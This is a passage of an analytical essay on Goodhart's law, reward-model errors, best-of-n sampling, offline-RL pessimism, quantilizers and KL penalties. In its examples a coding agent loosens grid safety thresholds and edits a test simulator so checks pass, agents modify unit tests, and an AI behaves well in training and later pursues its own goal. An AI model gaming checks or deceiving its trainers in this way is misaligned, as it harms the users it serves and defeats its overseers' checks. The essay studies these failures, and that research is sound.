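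The good result fails if the assumption is weakened even a little. Let true value be standard normal, and let the error be normal with a standard deviation of 2 if true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is still unbiased at every level of true value, and is now perfectly accurate about the best options. But very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre options, because large errors are more common than very large true values. Kwa and colleagues use this example to show that expected true value no longer grows without limit as the score rises. They put the limit at 0. It should be 1, because the mediocre options worth nearly 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score, but their conclusion still holds. If the error had a standard deviation of 2 for every option, expected true value would grow without limit, so making the proxy more accurate about the best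 options made selection worse.

### Extremal Goodhart

In the examples so far, one rule generates the errors everywhere. In *extremal Goodhart*, a different mechanism, selecting extreme proxy scores leads to situations where the usual link between proxy and true value no longer holds, as with the step counter on the dog. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen.

In the first, the proxy was always a simplification. Someone fits a straight line to data from ordinary cases, where the curve is nearly straight, and selection then pushes far out to where the curvature matters. The second is a change of regime. An anemometer may be accurate up to the wind speed it was designed for and read too low above it. However carefully someone checks it in ordinary weather, the checks carry no warning about storms. (They list two further kinds. In causal Goodhart, acting on the measure breaks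 its connection with the goal. Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with goals of their own.)

The economist Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, uses the example of a language model that can give one of three outputs to a prompt. An output's true value is the probability that it is acceptable. The reward model gives 60% weight to true acceptability and 40% to a spurious feature that people happened to favour in the training data.

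| Output | How often the original model produces it | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

On the original model's outputs, the reward seems to be a good guide to true acceptability. The correlation is about 0.88, because output A scores higher than output B on both and output C is rare. The average acceptability is 0.743. But C has the highest reward and the lowest acceptability, and it is the only output whose reward exceeds its true acceptability. As training puts more weight on reward, the model's outputs converge on C and average acceptability falls to 0.4.

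Gans considers training, but the same numbers can show what happens with *best-of-n sampling*, in which a model writes n outputs and the system returns the one with the highest reward:

| Outputs sampled | Chance that C wins | Expected acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.73 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

A little selection helps because it mostly chooses A over B. By 20 samples the gain is gone, and by 100 the user would have been much better off with a random output. This is worse than catastrophic Goodhart, where selection returns the user to the average result. It requires only a rare option that the proxy overrates and a search wide enough to find it, so it can happen without a heavy tail.

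In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct a case in which a small error leads to the worst available outcome. An agent moves between three states: a waiting state worth 0 per step, an unpleasant intermediate state worth −1, and a goal worth a large amount M. It can reach the goal only through the intermediate state, and after reaching the goal it has to wait a long time before it can try again.

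If M is 20 and the wait lasts 100 steps, an agent that keeps going for the goal earns 19 points every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the proxy matches the true reward in the other two states but gives the intermediate state a reward of 1, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. Under the proxy, going for the goal earns about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state forever earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

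The error in this example could plausibly come from learning rewards from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. A reward model trained on such choices can reward the means as if it were the end. Marklund and colleagues prove that a standard method of learning rewards makes this error under one model of how people choose. Their severe result, though, depends on an environment where the agent can't visit the goal often but can stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

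Small errors can therefore be disastrous. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that disastrous proxies can pass even very strict tests. In its example, two trains approach two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible switch settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. A proxy can match these values exactly on the first three settings and give the crash a value of 1. In the paper's model of a continuous world, no test that allows even a small rate of disagreement can exclude every such proxy, because a proxy with a thin enough spike in value at the worst state will always pass.

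Cross and colleagues note that they have shown only that these proxies exist, and that a proxy with a spike exactly at the worst state is not natural. They also consider proxies that include everything people care about but weight it differently. A restaurant's AI system might maximize a proxy that counts both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and still sacrifice satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. How much harm this can do depends on which combinations of the two are feasible. Maximizing the proxy at least guarantees that no other feasible combination would be better on both counts.

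### When a capable optimizer does worse than an uninformed one

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) aim to give a condition under which nearly any proxy a designer could realistically write down leads to disaster. This would be a stronger result than an existence proof, which needs only one bad proxy. They compare a capable agent with two benchmarks.

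One benchmark is an *uninformed policy*, a way of acting that contains no information about the environment or about what the designer wants. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies on the floor. This is useless but safe, because doing real harm also takes skill. The other is a highly capable agent that pursues a goal unrelated to the designer's. The authors assume that the world it produces is usually worth close to nothing to the designer, far less than the world with the robot on the floor. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two benchmarks. Setting the threshold at the best uninformed policy's performance gives a condition under which the capable agent does worse than that policy.

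The main theorem makes these assumptions:

- The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.
- Both true reward and proxy reward depend only on outcomes, and the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the environment.
- Which outcomes the agent can bring about is independent of which outcomes are good.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so knowing the value of one says nothing about the value of another.

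To stay above the threshold, the proxy must then contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

bits ≥ (1/a) × D

An outcome's attainability is the chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and a is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, and is roughly proportional to the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/a appears because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome and will then need another, so the designer has to specify something like a long list of alternatives.

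A proxy with fewer bits than this leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. Whether the bound is a practical obstacle depends on two numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the benchmark for an unrelated goal (including an allowance for its variability) is 0.01, and the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance. Then D is about 2.3 bits and the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, a modest amount of data. Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, since an outcome is the entire future history of the agent's observations, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

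The bound depends heavily on the last assumption. People learn values by generalizing, so someone who knows that one blackout is bad can guess that the next one will be too. A second theorem allows for some of this by grouping outcomes into cells, with perfect generalization inside a cell and none between cells. It gives a bound of the same form. The authors argue that the factor 1/a could remain huge, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together. That is reasonable if the cells are small. But if values generalize so broadly that a few cells cover most outcomes, a capable agent can probably reach one of the good cells, and the bound shrinks.

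They illustrate this with a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. The proxy counts outages and checks that the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both moves after seeing them, but the theorem concerns moves that nobody has yet thought to forbid.

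Another theorem covers agents that a KL penalty keeps close to the uninformed policies. If some of those policies sometimes turn out better than others, then for any positive number of bits of information there is a proxy and a penalty strength with which the agent beats the best uninformed policy. The same small amount of information can therefore be useful under light optimization pressure and disastrous under heavy pressure.

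### What happens in practice

In an early and well-known case, Clark and Amodei (2016) trained an agent to play a racing game, and it achieved a high score without completing the course. More recently, coding agents have modified the unit tests meant to check their work. Marklund and colleagues cite this behaviour, but observe that most reward hacking in the earlier literature was harmless and that designers can typically fix a particular failure once they find it. Such cases show that proxies can fail badly under selection, but people report them because they are striking, so they provide little evidence of how often such failures happen.

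Best-of-n sampling offers a cleaner test because the number of samples directly measures optimization pressure. With a perfect reward model, more samples can only help. If each sample is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of n samples is correct is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that 10 samples give a 97% chance of success when p is 0.3, and 50 samples give a 99.5% chance when p is 0.1.

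Real reward models fall short of this. According to the same guide, their errors begin to dominate beyond about 64 to 256 samples, and accuracy then levels off or declines. This is a rule of thumb, and the guide doesn't indicate how often each outcome occurs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites work from 2023 which found that performance in best-of-n sampling commonly rises and then falls as n increases. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, gives much the same explanation of the danger as premise 2, which is that a larger n makes it easier to find outputs that exploit the reward model's errors.

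Whether performance levels off or declines matters for the argument. If it levels off, extra search wastes computing power and inflates the score, but it doesn't make the chosen output worse. A decline requires heavy-tailed errors or errors that depend on the kind of output. Independent normal errors don't produce one, as the earlier table showed. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, so errors that depend on the kind of output are the more likely cause of a decline in models like those, though they call for more research into why outputs with large errors have low true value.

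One natural remedy is to score each output with several reward models, so that a bad output scores well only if all of them overrate it. *From Curiosity to Caution* cites evidence that this reduces reward hacking without eliminating it, and notes that organizations usually train only one reward model per domain because of the cost. Averaging the models' scores cancels the errors peculiar to each model but leaves the errors they share, such as a preference in the human feedback they were all trained on. A wide enough search can still find outputs that benefit from these shared errors.

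## How far selected errors resemble an adversary's moves

When a search selects a badly overrated option, the result can look like sabotage. Premise 3 holds that the resemblance is close enough to justify the caution appropriate to a rigged urn. The resemblance can be very close when a system always takes the top-scoring option. It weakens as soon as the choice includes some randomness, because a search can only find errors that already exist, while an adversary can put an error in whichever option is chosen.

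### One bad plan in a thousand

Suppose an AI system scores 1,000 plans. For 999 of them the score is exactly right, and these scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The remaining plan, which nobody planted, scores 11 but is worth −20. The average error in the scores is only 0.031, and a random check of 100 plans would miss the bad one 90% of the time.

How much harm it does depends on how the system chooses:

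- A random draw from all 1,000 plans picks the bad plan 0.1% of the time and has an expected true value of about 5.
- A random draw from the ten highest-scoring plans picks it 10% of the time and has an expected true value of about 7.
- A maximizer picks it every time and gets −20.

Now suppose all 1,000 scores start out accurate, but a rigger can ruin any one plan without changing its score. The table compares the rigger with an accident.

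| How one plan comes to be badly overrated | Random draw hits it | Draw from the top ten hits it | Maximizer hits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| By accident, and it scores 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| By accident, and it has the top score | 0.1% | 10% | 100% |
| A rigger who knows the rule ruins a plan before the draw | 0.1% | 10% | 100% |
| A rigger ruins the chosen plan after the draw | 100% | 100% | 100% |

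An accidental error in the top-ranked option affects each chooser exactly as often as one planted by an adversary who knows the chooser's rule but has to act before the draw. The maximizer would do no worse against an adversary who acts last, because anyone who knows the scores can predict its choice. It therefore fares as badly with an accidental error at the top as it would against an adversary who moved after it.

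Drawing at random from the ten highest-ranked options is much safer than taking the top one, but only if nobody can act after the draw. Similarly, Raiffa's coin toss protected the bettor only when the urn had already been filled. The maxmin rule values every option as though an adversary could rig the outcome after the choice is made. That can be a fair description of a maximizer's situation, but it exaggerates the danger to a system that randomizes, and soft optimization uses randomization to reduce that danger.

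The comparison also depends on which plan the error happens to affect. If the same error had raised a plan from −26 to a score of 5, the maximizer would not have chosen that plan. Someone rigging the scores would put the error where it changed the choice.

### What a rigger can do that a search cannot

A plan found by search has the same flaws whether or not the system picks it, whereas someone who rigs an urn after seeing the bet makes the facts depend on the choice. State-act independence therefore holds for search, and Savage's theory applies without the redescription that the rigged urn required. The choice only determines which plan's errors the system ends up with. An expected-utility maximizer can account for this by estimating a plan's expected value given its high score.

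A search also cannot create an error. The AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant opens his essay *Optimization Amplifies* with a puzzle about numbers written with only 0s and 1s in several bases at once. The number 82,000 has this property in bases 2 to 5, and people have checked every number up to 2,000 digits and found none that also works in base 6. A commenter objects that the puzzle undermines the essay, since building a superintelligence won't create such a number. The commenter is right, and search can't create proxy errors either. If a proxy overrates no plan, any amount of search is safe, whereas a rigger could still ruin whichever plan the system chose.

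The same is true even of an agent that edits the simulator meant to test its code. Editing the simulator was already one of its available plans, and the proxy already overrated that plan.

A rigger has to know what the chooser picked and how to make it fail, whereas a search needs only the scores. Still, a system can search better if it has more computing power or knows more about its evaluator. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* describes a range of such knowledge, from a rough idea of how the evaluation works, through the ability to query the evaluator, to full access to its weights and source code. A system with full access can look for flaws directly, which brings its knowledge close to a rigger's.

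Even so, a search for high scores has a different aim from an adversary's. If two plans both score 11, but one is worth 0 and the other −20, the search ranks them equally, while an adversary would prefer the one worth −20. Among plans with equal errors, the search picks the one with the highest true value, because that plan has the highest score.

For the size of the error, we can calculate how close the resemblance is. Let the true values and errors of n plans be independent normal draws with standard deviations s_V and s_X, and let m again be the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. The winner's expected error is then m × s_X² / √(s_V² + s_X²). Compare this with a rigger who cannot invent errors but can swap the chosen plan's error for the largest of the n errors. That error has an expected size of m × s_X. Dividing one by the other gives

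winner's expected error / largest error available = s_X / √(s_V² + s_X²)

| Spread of the errors, with true values at 1 | Winner's error as a share of the largest available |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 3 | 95% |

In this model, a wider search increases the winner's error and what the rigger could do by the same proportion, so the share does not depend on the number of plans. A noisier proxy does make selection more like rigging. With heavy-tailed errors and light-tailed true values, however, a wider search pushes the share towards 100%, because the plan with the largest error eventually gets the top score.

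An adversary who can invent errors is limited only by the uncertainty set. If the set allows errors of up to 10, the maxmin rule assumes an error of 10. In the earlier search of 1,000 options with normal errors, the chosen option's expected error was only 2.3.

### Extreme cases and real opponents

Garrabrant made a similar distinction in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the post that he and David Manheim later expanded into a paper. His examples use height as a proxy for basketball ability. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 m), but he needed leg braces and had little feeling in his legs. Choosing him for his height would be an example of extremal Goodhart, with nobody trying to mislead the scout. If hopeful players lie about their height because they know scouts select on it, that is *adversarial Goodhart*, in which optimizing a proxy gives other agents a reason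 to make their own goals coincide with high scores.

His mathematical example of the extremal kind has no agents in it. A proxy and true value follow a correlated bell curve, but only points within some distance of the centre are possible. Suppose the correlation is 0.8, both have a standard deviation of 1 before the cut-off, and the distance is 5. Expected true value at first rises with the proxy score, reaching about 2.7 when the score is near 3.7. Beyond that, expected true value falls because the boundary increasingly limits how high true value can be. The highest possible score is 5, and the only point with that score has a true value of 0, which is average.

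For the adversarial kind, Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator whose metric is her goal plus noise. Another agent sees this metric and then selects options using its own metric, the agent's goal multiplied by the regulator's noise. If the noise averages zero, the agent's metric has no correlation with the agent's goal over all the options. Once the regulator keeps only high scorers, her selection leaves mostly positive noise, so the agent's metric starts to track the agent's goal.

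This agent acts after learning the metric and before the regulator selects, like the rigger in the table who knows the rule but has to move before the draw. Once a bad option has the top score, the effect on the regulator is the same whether an agent or an accident put it there. An agent makes that outcome more likely, because an accidental error has to be large enough and fall in the right place, and an agent can arrange both. Garrabrant adds that an adversary can exploit extremal Goodhart, because it is easier to manipulate a few cases with extreme scores than every case.

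The diagnosis matters because the remedies conflict. For extremal Goodhart, Garrabrant recommends choosing an option with a high score, but not one so high that it belongs to an unfamiliar domain. For adversaries, he suggests either keeping the proxy secret, which he doesn't expect to work against a superintelligence, or choosing a very simple proxy and optimizing it extremely hard. If a rocket has to reach Mars as fast as possible, an adversary may have no room to add anything that slows it down. He warns that this is not a good plan, because the fastest rocket would probably accelerate too quickly for its passengers to survive.

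*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that Garrabrant defines the extremal case statistically and the adversarial case in terms of agents, though its author has since mostly accepted this. Both cases can also occur in the same system. Garrabrant's adversarial cases include an AI that behaves well in training, while it lacks the power to take over, and later pursues its own goal. If developers produce such an AI by selecting for good behaviour in training, they face an actual opponent without any outside interference, and premise 3 no longer needs an analogy.

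### Security thinking without an opponent

The main claim of *Optimization Amplifies* is that strong selection changes which errors are small enough to ignore. A single draw from a standard normal distribution exceeds 4 about 0.003% of the time, but the largest of a million draws almost always does.

In Garrabrant's other example, the target is slightly wrong. You draw random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from 0.499, which is slightly closer to 0 than to 1. With 10 numbers, the one you keep is in the upper half 51% of the time. With 1,000 the figure is 93%, and with 10,000 it is practically 100%. Moving the target to 0.501 would make almost no difference with 10 numbers, but with 10,000 you would almost certainly keep a number near 0 instead of one near 1. Garrabrant notes that this sensitivity to small changes under heavy search is true of optimization in general, with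 or without an adversary.

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had made the same point about computer security, where experts assume that somebody clever will look for flaws. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a character explains that a component that would never fail on random inputs may fail once an attacker searches for the rare input that breaks it. She says the optimization matters more than the adversary. She adds that the enemy's cleverness makes no difference if a system has no way of misbehaving.

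Critics reply that security is a poor model for training an AI system to have good values, because attackers adapt to a defence and the training process doesn't. A security measure that stops 99% of new attacks soon stops almost none, as attackers learn to use the other 1%. A training method that produces a well-behaved system 99% of the time doesn't become less reliable in this way.

Both sides can be right, because the two 99% figures measure different things. A developer who trains one system with a 99% reliable method has a 1% chance of failure, and no amount of worry about adversaries changes that. But suppose an evaluator judges 99% of *plans* correctly and gives top marks to the other 1%, all of them bad. If a system considers 1,000 independently drawn plans, the chance that none of them fools the evaluator is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. The errors have not adapted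 to anything. The system has simply looked at enough plans to find some. (Developers who train many systems and keep the one with the best safety score are searching over training runs, so they cannot rely on the 99% there either.)

*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* tries to find the pressure in learning itself. Its author thinks that talk of strange selection forces fails to persuade people because it doesn't explain the mechanism. The argument goes like this:

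1. Developers rely on assumptions, for example that their reviewers will catch any serious flaw in the system's code.
2. A more capable learner is better at finding out what is true.
3. If an assumption is false, a more capable learner is more likely to discover that, or something that follows from it.
4. So if an assumption is false, the developers would be better off with a less capable learner, which is how people normally feel about an opponent.

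In the essay's hypothetical example, trainers reward a superhuman programmer for performance and penalize it for security holes. One day it writes a program with a hole they can't detect. They give it the highest reward, which reinforces writing such holes.

Selection in biology can have this kind of effect without anyone intending it. Michael Wade repeatedly selected insect populations for low numbers of adults, which could come about in several ways. Some populations became less fertile, as one might have hoped, but others developed more slowly, and others ate more of their own eggs and larvae.

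A commenter on the essay points out that step 3 matters less than it seems. A nuclear reactor built on a false assumption can fail without understanding anything, and an intelligent system might notice that an assumption will fail and do nothing about it. The author answers that these assumptions concern the learner itself, such as what it will pick up from its training data. This narrows the claim considerably, and it fits the superhuman programmer, where the reward reinforces undetected holes, better than false assumptions in general.

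There is less disagreement over the word "adversary" than the argument suggests. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* grants that the right attitude is not identical to the security mindset, because an AI should not be an adversary if it is built well, but warns that this is a large "if". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain more generally that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. The calculation with 1,000 plans doesn't rely on analogy, but its result depends on what share of plans would fool the evaluator, and the 1% used for that share was invented.

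### Designs that search for flattering inputs

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, accepts that searching hard for highly rated plans is disastrous and concludes that nobody should build systems that do it. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, he describes a common design in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. If the actor's only goal is a high rating, it has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader. The designers have then set one part of their system against another, and must hope that the grader isn't fooled. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of comparable intelligence.

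Turner compares two ways a mother might change a child who has been misbehaving at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about her judging that he works hard. A child who wants the judgment has a reason to study his mother's weaknesses, and this gets worse as he gets cleverer. A child who wants to work hard may sometimes misjudge a plan, but he isn't looking for plans he would misjudge, and he would avoid them if he could foresee them, since they lead to less work. Turner adds that ordinary people who think of a few plans and choose the one that feels best are not searching for the plan that would feel best out of all possible plans.

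His objection has limits, some of which he states himself. A grader that gives 1 to a single fully specified plan and 0 to everything else is completely safe to maximize, because no other plan can score well by mistake. The problem should also be mild when there are very few possible actions. And someone could still deceive the child who values hard work by deliberately feeding him misleading information.

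The objection also concerns what a system is trying to do, but a search can take place outside the system. In best-of-n sampling, a few lines of code outside the language model make the final choice. Even if the model is trying to be helpful and is not aiming at the reward model's approval, the code will pick the output that the reward model overrates most if that output has the highest total score. Turner explicitly sets aside the grading of behaviour during training, but training can also reinforce a flaw that the trainers fail to see, as with the superhuman programmer.

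If Turner is right that such systems are avoidable, premise 3 applies only to some designs. Developers could then use a maxmin rule to make a dangerous design safer, or they could replace the design. How much replacing it helps depends on whether they can get useful plans without selecting them strongly by some fallible measure.

### A formal test with fixed data

The best place to test premise 3 mathematically is *offline reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns how to act from a fixed set of records and cannot try anything new. Researchers have proved that a form of worst-case reasoning helps such a system, even though nobody is trying to deceive it.

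In the simplest case, each action has a true average reward, and the records contain some noisy rewards for each action. A *greedy* learner computes the average recorded reward for each action and takes the action with the highest average. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, break down how much worse this is than the best action. In the terms used here,

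loss ≤ (proxy error of the chosen action) − (proxy error of the best action)

As in the optimizer's curse, the learner's estimate of the best action's reward is correct on average, but its estimate for the action it chooses is too high on average, because it used the same records to estimate the rewards and to choose. Jin and colleagues call this dependence *spurious correlation*. It is worst when some actions have very few records, because a single lucky reward can then make a poor action look best.

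Their remedy is to subtract a margin from each estimate, with a larger margin where there are fewer records. Suppose the margins are wide enough that every estimate is within its margin of the truth. The learner takes the action with the highest penalized estimate. Then:

- The chosen action is worth at least its penalized estimate.
- That is at least as high as the best action's penalized estimate.
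- The best action's penalized estimate is at most two margins below its true value.

So the loss is at most twice the margin of the best action, no matter how many untested actions there are or how good some of them looked by chance. Jin and colleagues prove a similar bound for decisions made over many steps, where the loss is at most twice the expected sum of the margins along the best policy's path.

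This *pessimistic* rule is a maxmin rule. Its uncertainty set contains every combination of rewards within the margins, and the penalized estimate is an action's worst-case value. So in this case selection alone, without a rigger, gives a reason to choose by the worst case.

The theorem allows whoever collected the data to have chosen the actions in any way, even maliciously, but it requires the recorded rewards to come from the real environment. In practice, learners also need good estimates of their own uncertainty. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) supplements the pessimistic rule with a term that keeps the learner close to the recorded behaviour, and gradually weakens that term during training.

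### Why pessimism needs a further reason

Pessimism can be proved to work well, but so can other rules. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compared it with the greedy rule and with an *optimistic* rule that adds the margin instead of subtracting it. They measured each rule by its worst-case *regret*, which is its largest expected loss relative to the best action across all the problems it might face. With margins of a suitable size, all three rules are within a logarithmic factor of the lowest worst-case regret any rule could achieve.

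For example, suppose one action has 100 records and ten others have one each. The rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and the margin is 3 divided by the square root of the number of records, which is 0.3 for the well-tested action and 3 for each of the others.

| True average rewards | Pessimist picks a better action | Greedy learner does | Optimist does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-tested action 0.5, the others 0 | 99% | 3% | under 1% |
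| Well-tested action 0, the others 0.5 | 13% | over 99% | over 99% |

An adversary would make the untested actions good to hurt a pessimist and bad to hurt an optimist. So even if an adversary chose the problem to do as much damage as possible, that would be no reason to prefer pessimism, at least when damage means regret. This counts against arguing from a hostile opponent to the maxmin rule.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that, for any rule, there are problems on which its regret is arbitrarily many times that of some other reasonable rule. They therefore suggest a further criterion, which divides the regret on each problem by how hard it is to predict the best action's value, even for someone told which action is best. By this measure pessimism is nearly optimal, and the greedy and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily bad. The criterion gives more weight to problems where the records contain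 a lot of information about the best action. That is sensible if competent people produced the records, since they will have used good actions often, but less so if the records come from people who avoided the best action.

They also give a more direct reason, which depends on the number of actions. Suppose that m of k actions have plenty of records and the rest have one each, with every choice of the m equally likely. Then their regret bound for pessimism is lower than their bound for optimism with a probability of at least 1 − m!(k − m)!/k!. This minimum is 50% for two actions with one well tested, 83% for four with two well tested, and 99.6% for ten with five well tested. These figures compare bounds, not actual losses, but in their simulations too, pessimism was the best of the three rules on a larger share of problems as the number of actions grew.

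So pessimism becomes more attractive as the search widens, much as the argument about optimizers would lead us to expect. But this support for a worst-case rule comes from assigning a probability to each problem and averaging over them, which is the method the maxmin rule was supposed to replace.

### Pessimism in language-model sampling

The same idea can be applied to best-of-n sampling by subtracting a margin from the reward of any output unlike those that people have reviewed. In Gans's three-output example, the overrated output C had a reward of 0.64, slightly above the 0.62 for A, the best output. Suppose people have reviewed 100 typical outputs, including 49 examples of A and 2 of C, and each output's margin is 0.2 divided by the square root of the number of times it was reviewed. A's penalized reward is then 0.59 and C's is 0.50, so the system prefers A.

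Suppose that people review 10,000 outputs instead, including 200 examples of C, and the reward model keeps its 40% weight on the spurious feature. The margins shrink, A's penalized reward becomes 0.617 and C's becomes 0.626, and the pessimistic system goes back to choosing C, so more data has made its choice worse. In the theorems, errors come from having too few records, so they shrink as records accumulate. Here the error comes from the reviewers' preference for the spurious feature, and reviewing more outputs doesn't remove it. To guard against it, the uncertainty set would have to include mistakes that the reviewers share, and we can't infer the size of those mistakes from the number of reviews.

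## Soft optimization as the answer to a worst-case problem

A pessimistic system that subtracts a margin from every score still takes the option with the highest adjusted score. *Soft optimization* instead favours high-scoring actions only to a limited degree, usually by choosing at random with better odds for better scores. Several soft optimizers are exact solutions to maxmin problems. In these problems, an adversary picks the errors in the proxy scores from an uncertainty set, and the system chooses the *policy*, a probability for each action, that does best against the worst errors in that set.

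### Taylor's adversary with a budget

The best-known soft optimizer is the *quantilizer*, which draws at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by the proxy. If the base distribution is the plans people would ordinarily make, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the best-scoring tenth. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed it in a workshop paper that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). Her example of the danger is a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it crashes the market.

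Suppose the designers know that the proxy's overestimates average at most k over the base distribution D, and know nothing else about them. An adversary may then push the true value of any action below its score, as long as the average reduction over D is no more than k. Write P(a) for the probability that the policy gives to action a, D(a) for its probability under the base distribution, and c(a) for the reduction. The worst case follows in three steps:

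1. The policy's expected loss is the sum of P(a) × c(a), which equals the sum of D(a) × c(a) × [P(a)/D(a)].
2. The terms D(a) × c(a) add up to at most k, so the loss is at most k times the largest ratio P(a)/D(a).
3. The adversary can cause exactly this loss by spending the whole budget on the action with the largest ratio, lowering its true value by k/D(a).

So the policy guarantees

expected proxy score − k × (largest ratio of P to D)

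If the policy ever takes an action that D never takes, there is no guarantee, because the adversary can ruin that action without using any of the budget.

If the ratio is capped at t, no action can have more than t times its base probability, and the worst-case loss is at most k × t. Within that cap, the system can focus on its score. It should give the top-scoring action its full allowance, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This uses up the top 1/t of the base distribution, so the policy is a quantilizer with q = 1/t. The best policy uses the q that maximizes (average score of the top q) − k/q.

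Suppose ten actions are equally likely under D, with scores from 1 to 10, and k is 0.45. The adversary's total budget is then 4.5 points.

| Policy | Expected score | Largest ratio | Worst-case loss | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the best | 10 | 10 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Draw from the top two | 9.5 | 5 | 2.25 | 7.25 |
| Draw from the top three | 9 | 3.33 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Draw from the top four | 8.5 | 2.5 | 1.13 | 7.38 |
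| Draw from all ten | 5.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 5.05 |

Drawing from the top three gives the best guarantee of any policy, including those with uneven probabilities. The adversary can lower the actions that score 10, 9 and 8 to a true value of 7.5 each, which uses its whole budget of 2.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 4.5 points. Then no action is worth more than 7.5, so no policy can guarantee more than that.

### Why the best policy is random

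If a system always takes the same action, the adversary can spend the budget on that action and take 4.5 points off it. The best predictable policy is therefore to take the top-scoring action, which guarantees 5.5 points. A random draw from the top three actions is worth two points more because the adversary has to spread the budget over all three or gamble on one.

Randomizing works only if the adversary knows the policy but has to commit before the draw, as with Raiffa's coin toss. An adversary who sees the draw can take 4.5 points off whichever action comes up. The draw from the top three then guarantees 9 − 4.5 = 4.5, which is worse than always taking the best action. Taylor's adversary, which commits before the draw, is the fairer model of a search, because a search can only find errors that already exist.

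How random the policy should be depends on k. In the ten-action example:

- If k is below 0.1, the system should always take the top scorer.
- Between 0.1 and 0.3 it should draw from the top two, and between 0.3 and 0.6 from the top three.
- Above 4.5 it should draw from all ten, which amounts to imitating the base distribution.

So maximizing can be the right answer to a worst-case problem, but only when the highest-scoring option is fairly common under D. If k is 0.45 and people choose that option once in a million times, the adversary could take 450,000 points off it. If even the best guarantee is worse than doing nothing, the system should do nothing.

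LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Best-of-n sampling is an easy approximation, though. The chance that it picks an action a is at most the chance that a appears among the n samples, which is at most n × D(a), so the worst-case loss is at most n × k. Best-of-n is a little less efficient than a true quantilizer. With the ten actions, the best n is 5, which guarantees about 6.95, compared with 7.5 for the quantilizer.

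### The adversary behind a KL penalty

The KL penalty in RLHF is already a kind of soft optimization. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, unified and extended earlier work showing that such penalties also hedge against an adversary. Suppose the system maximizes

expected score − (1/β) × KL(P, D)

where a smaller β means a stronger penalty. This gives the same policy as a maxmin problem in which the adversary may choose any reductions c for which the average of e^(β × c(a)) over D is at most 1. For a given policy, the worst such reduction is

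c(a) = (1/β) × ln(P(a)/D(a))

The adversary lowers an action's value if the policy gives it more probability than D does, and raises it if the policy gives it less. The average reduction in value under the policy equals the KL penalty.

The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to D(a) × e^(β × score). The table compares this policy at β = 1 with the quantilizer for the ten actions.

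| Score | Quantilizer's probability | True value after the quantilizer's adversary | Probability under the KL penalty | True value after the KL adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 7.5 | 63% | 8.16 |
| 9 | 33% | 7.5 | 23% | 8.16 |
| 8 | 33% | 7.5 | 9% | 8.16 |
| 7 | 0% | 7 | 3% | 8.16 |
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.008% | 8.16 |

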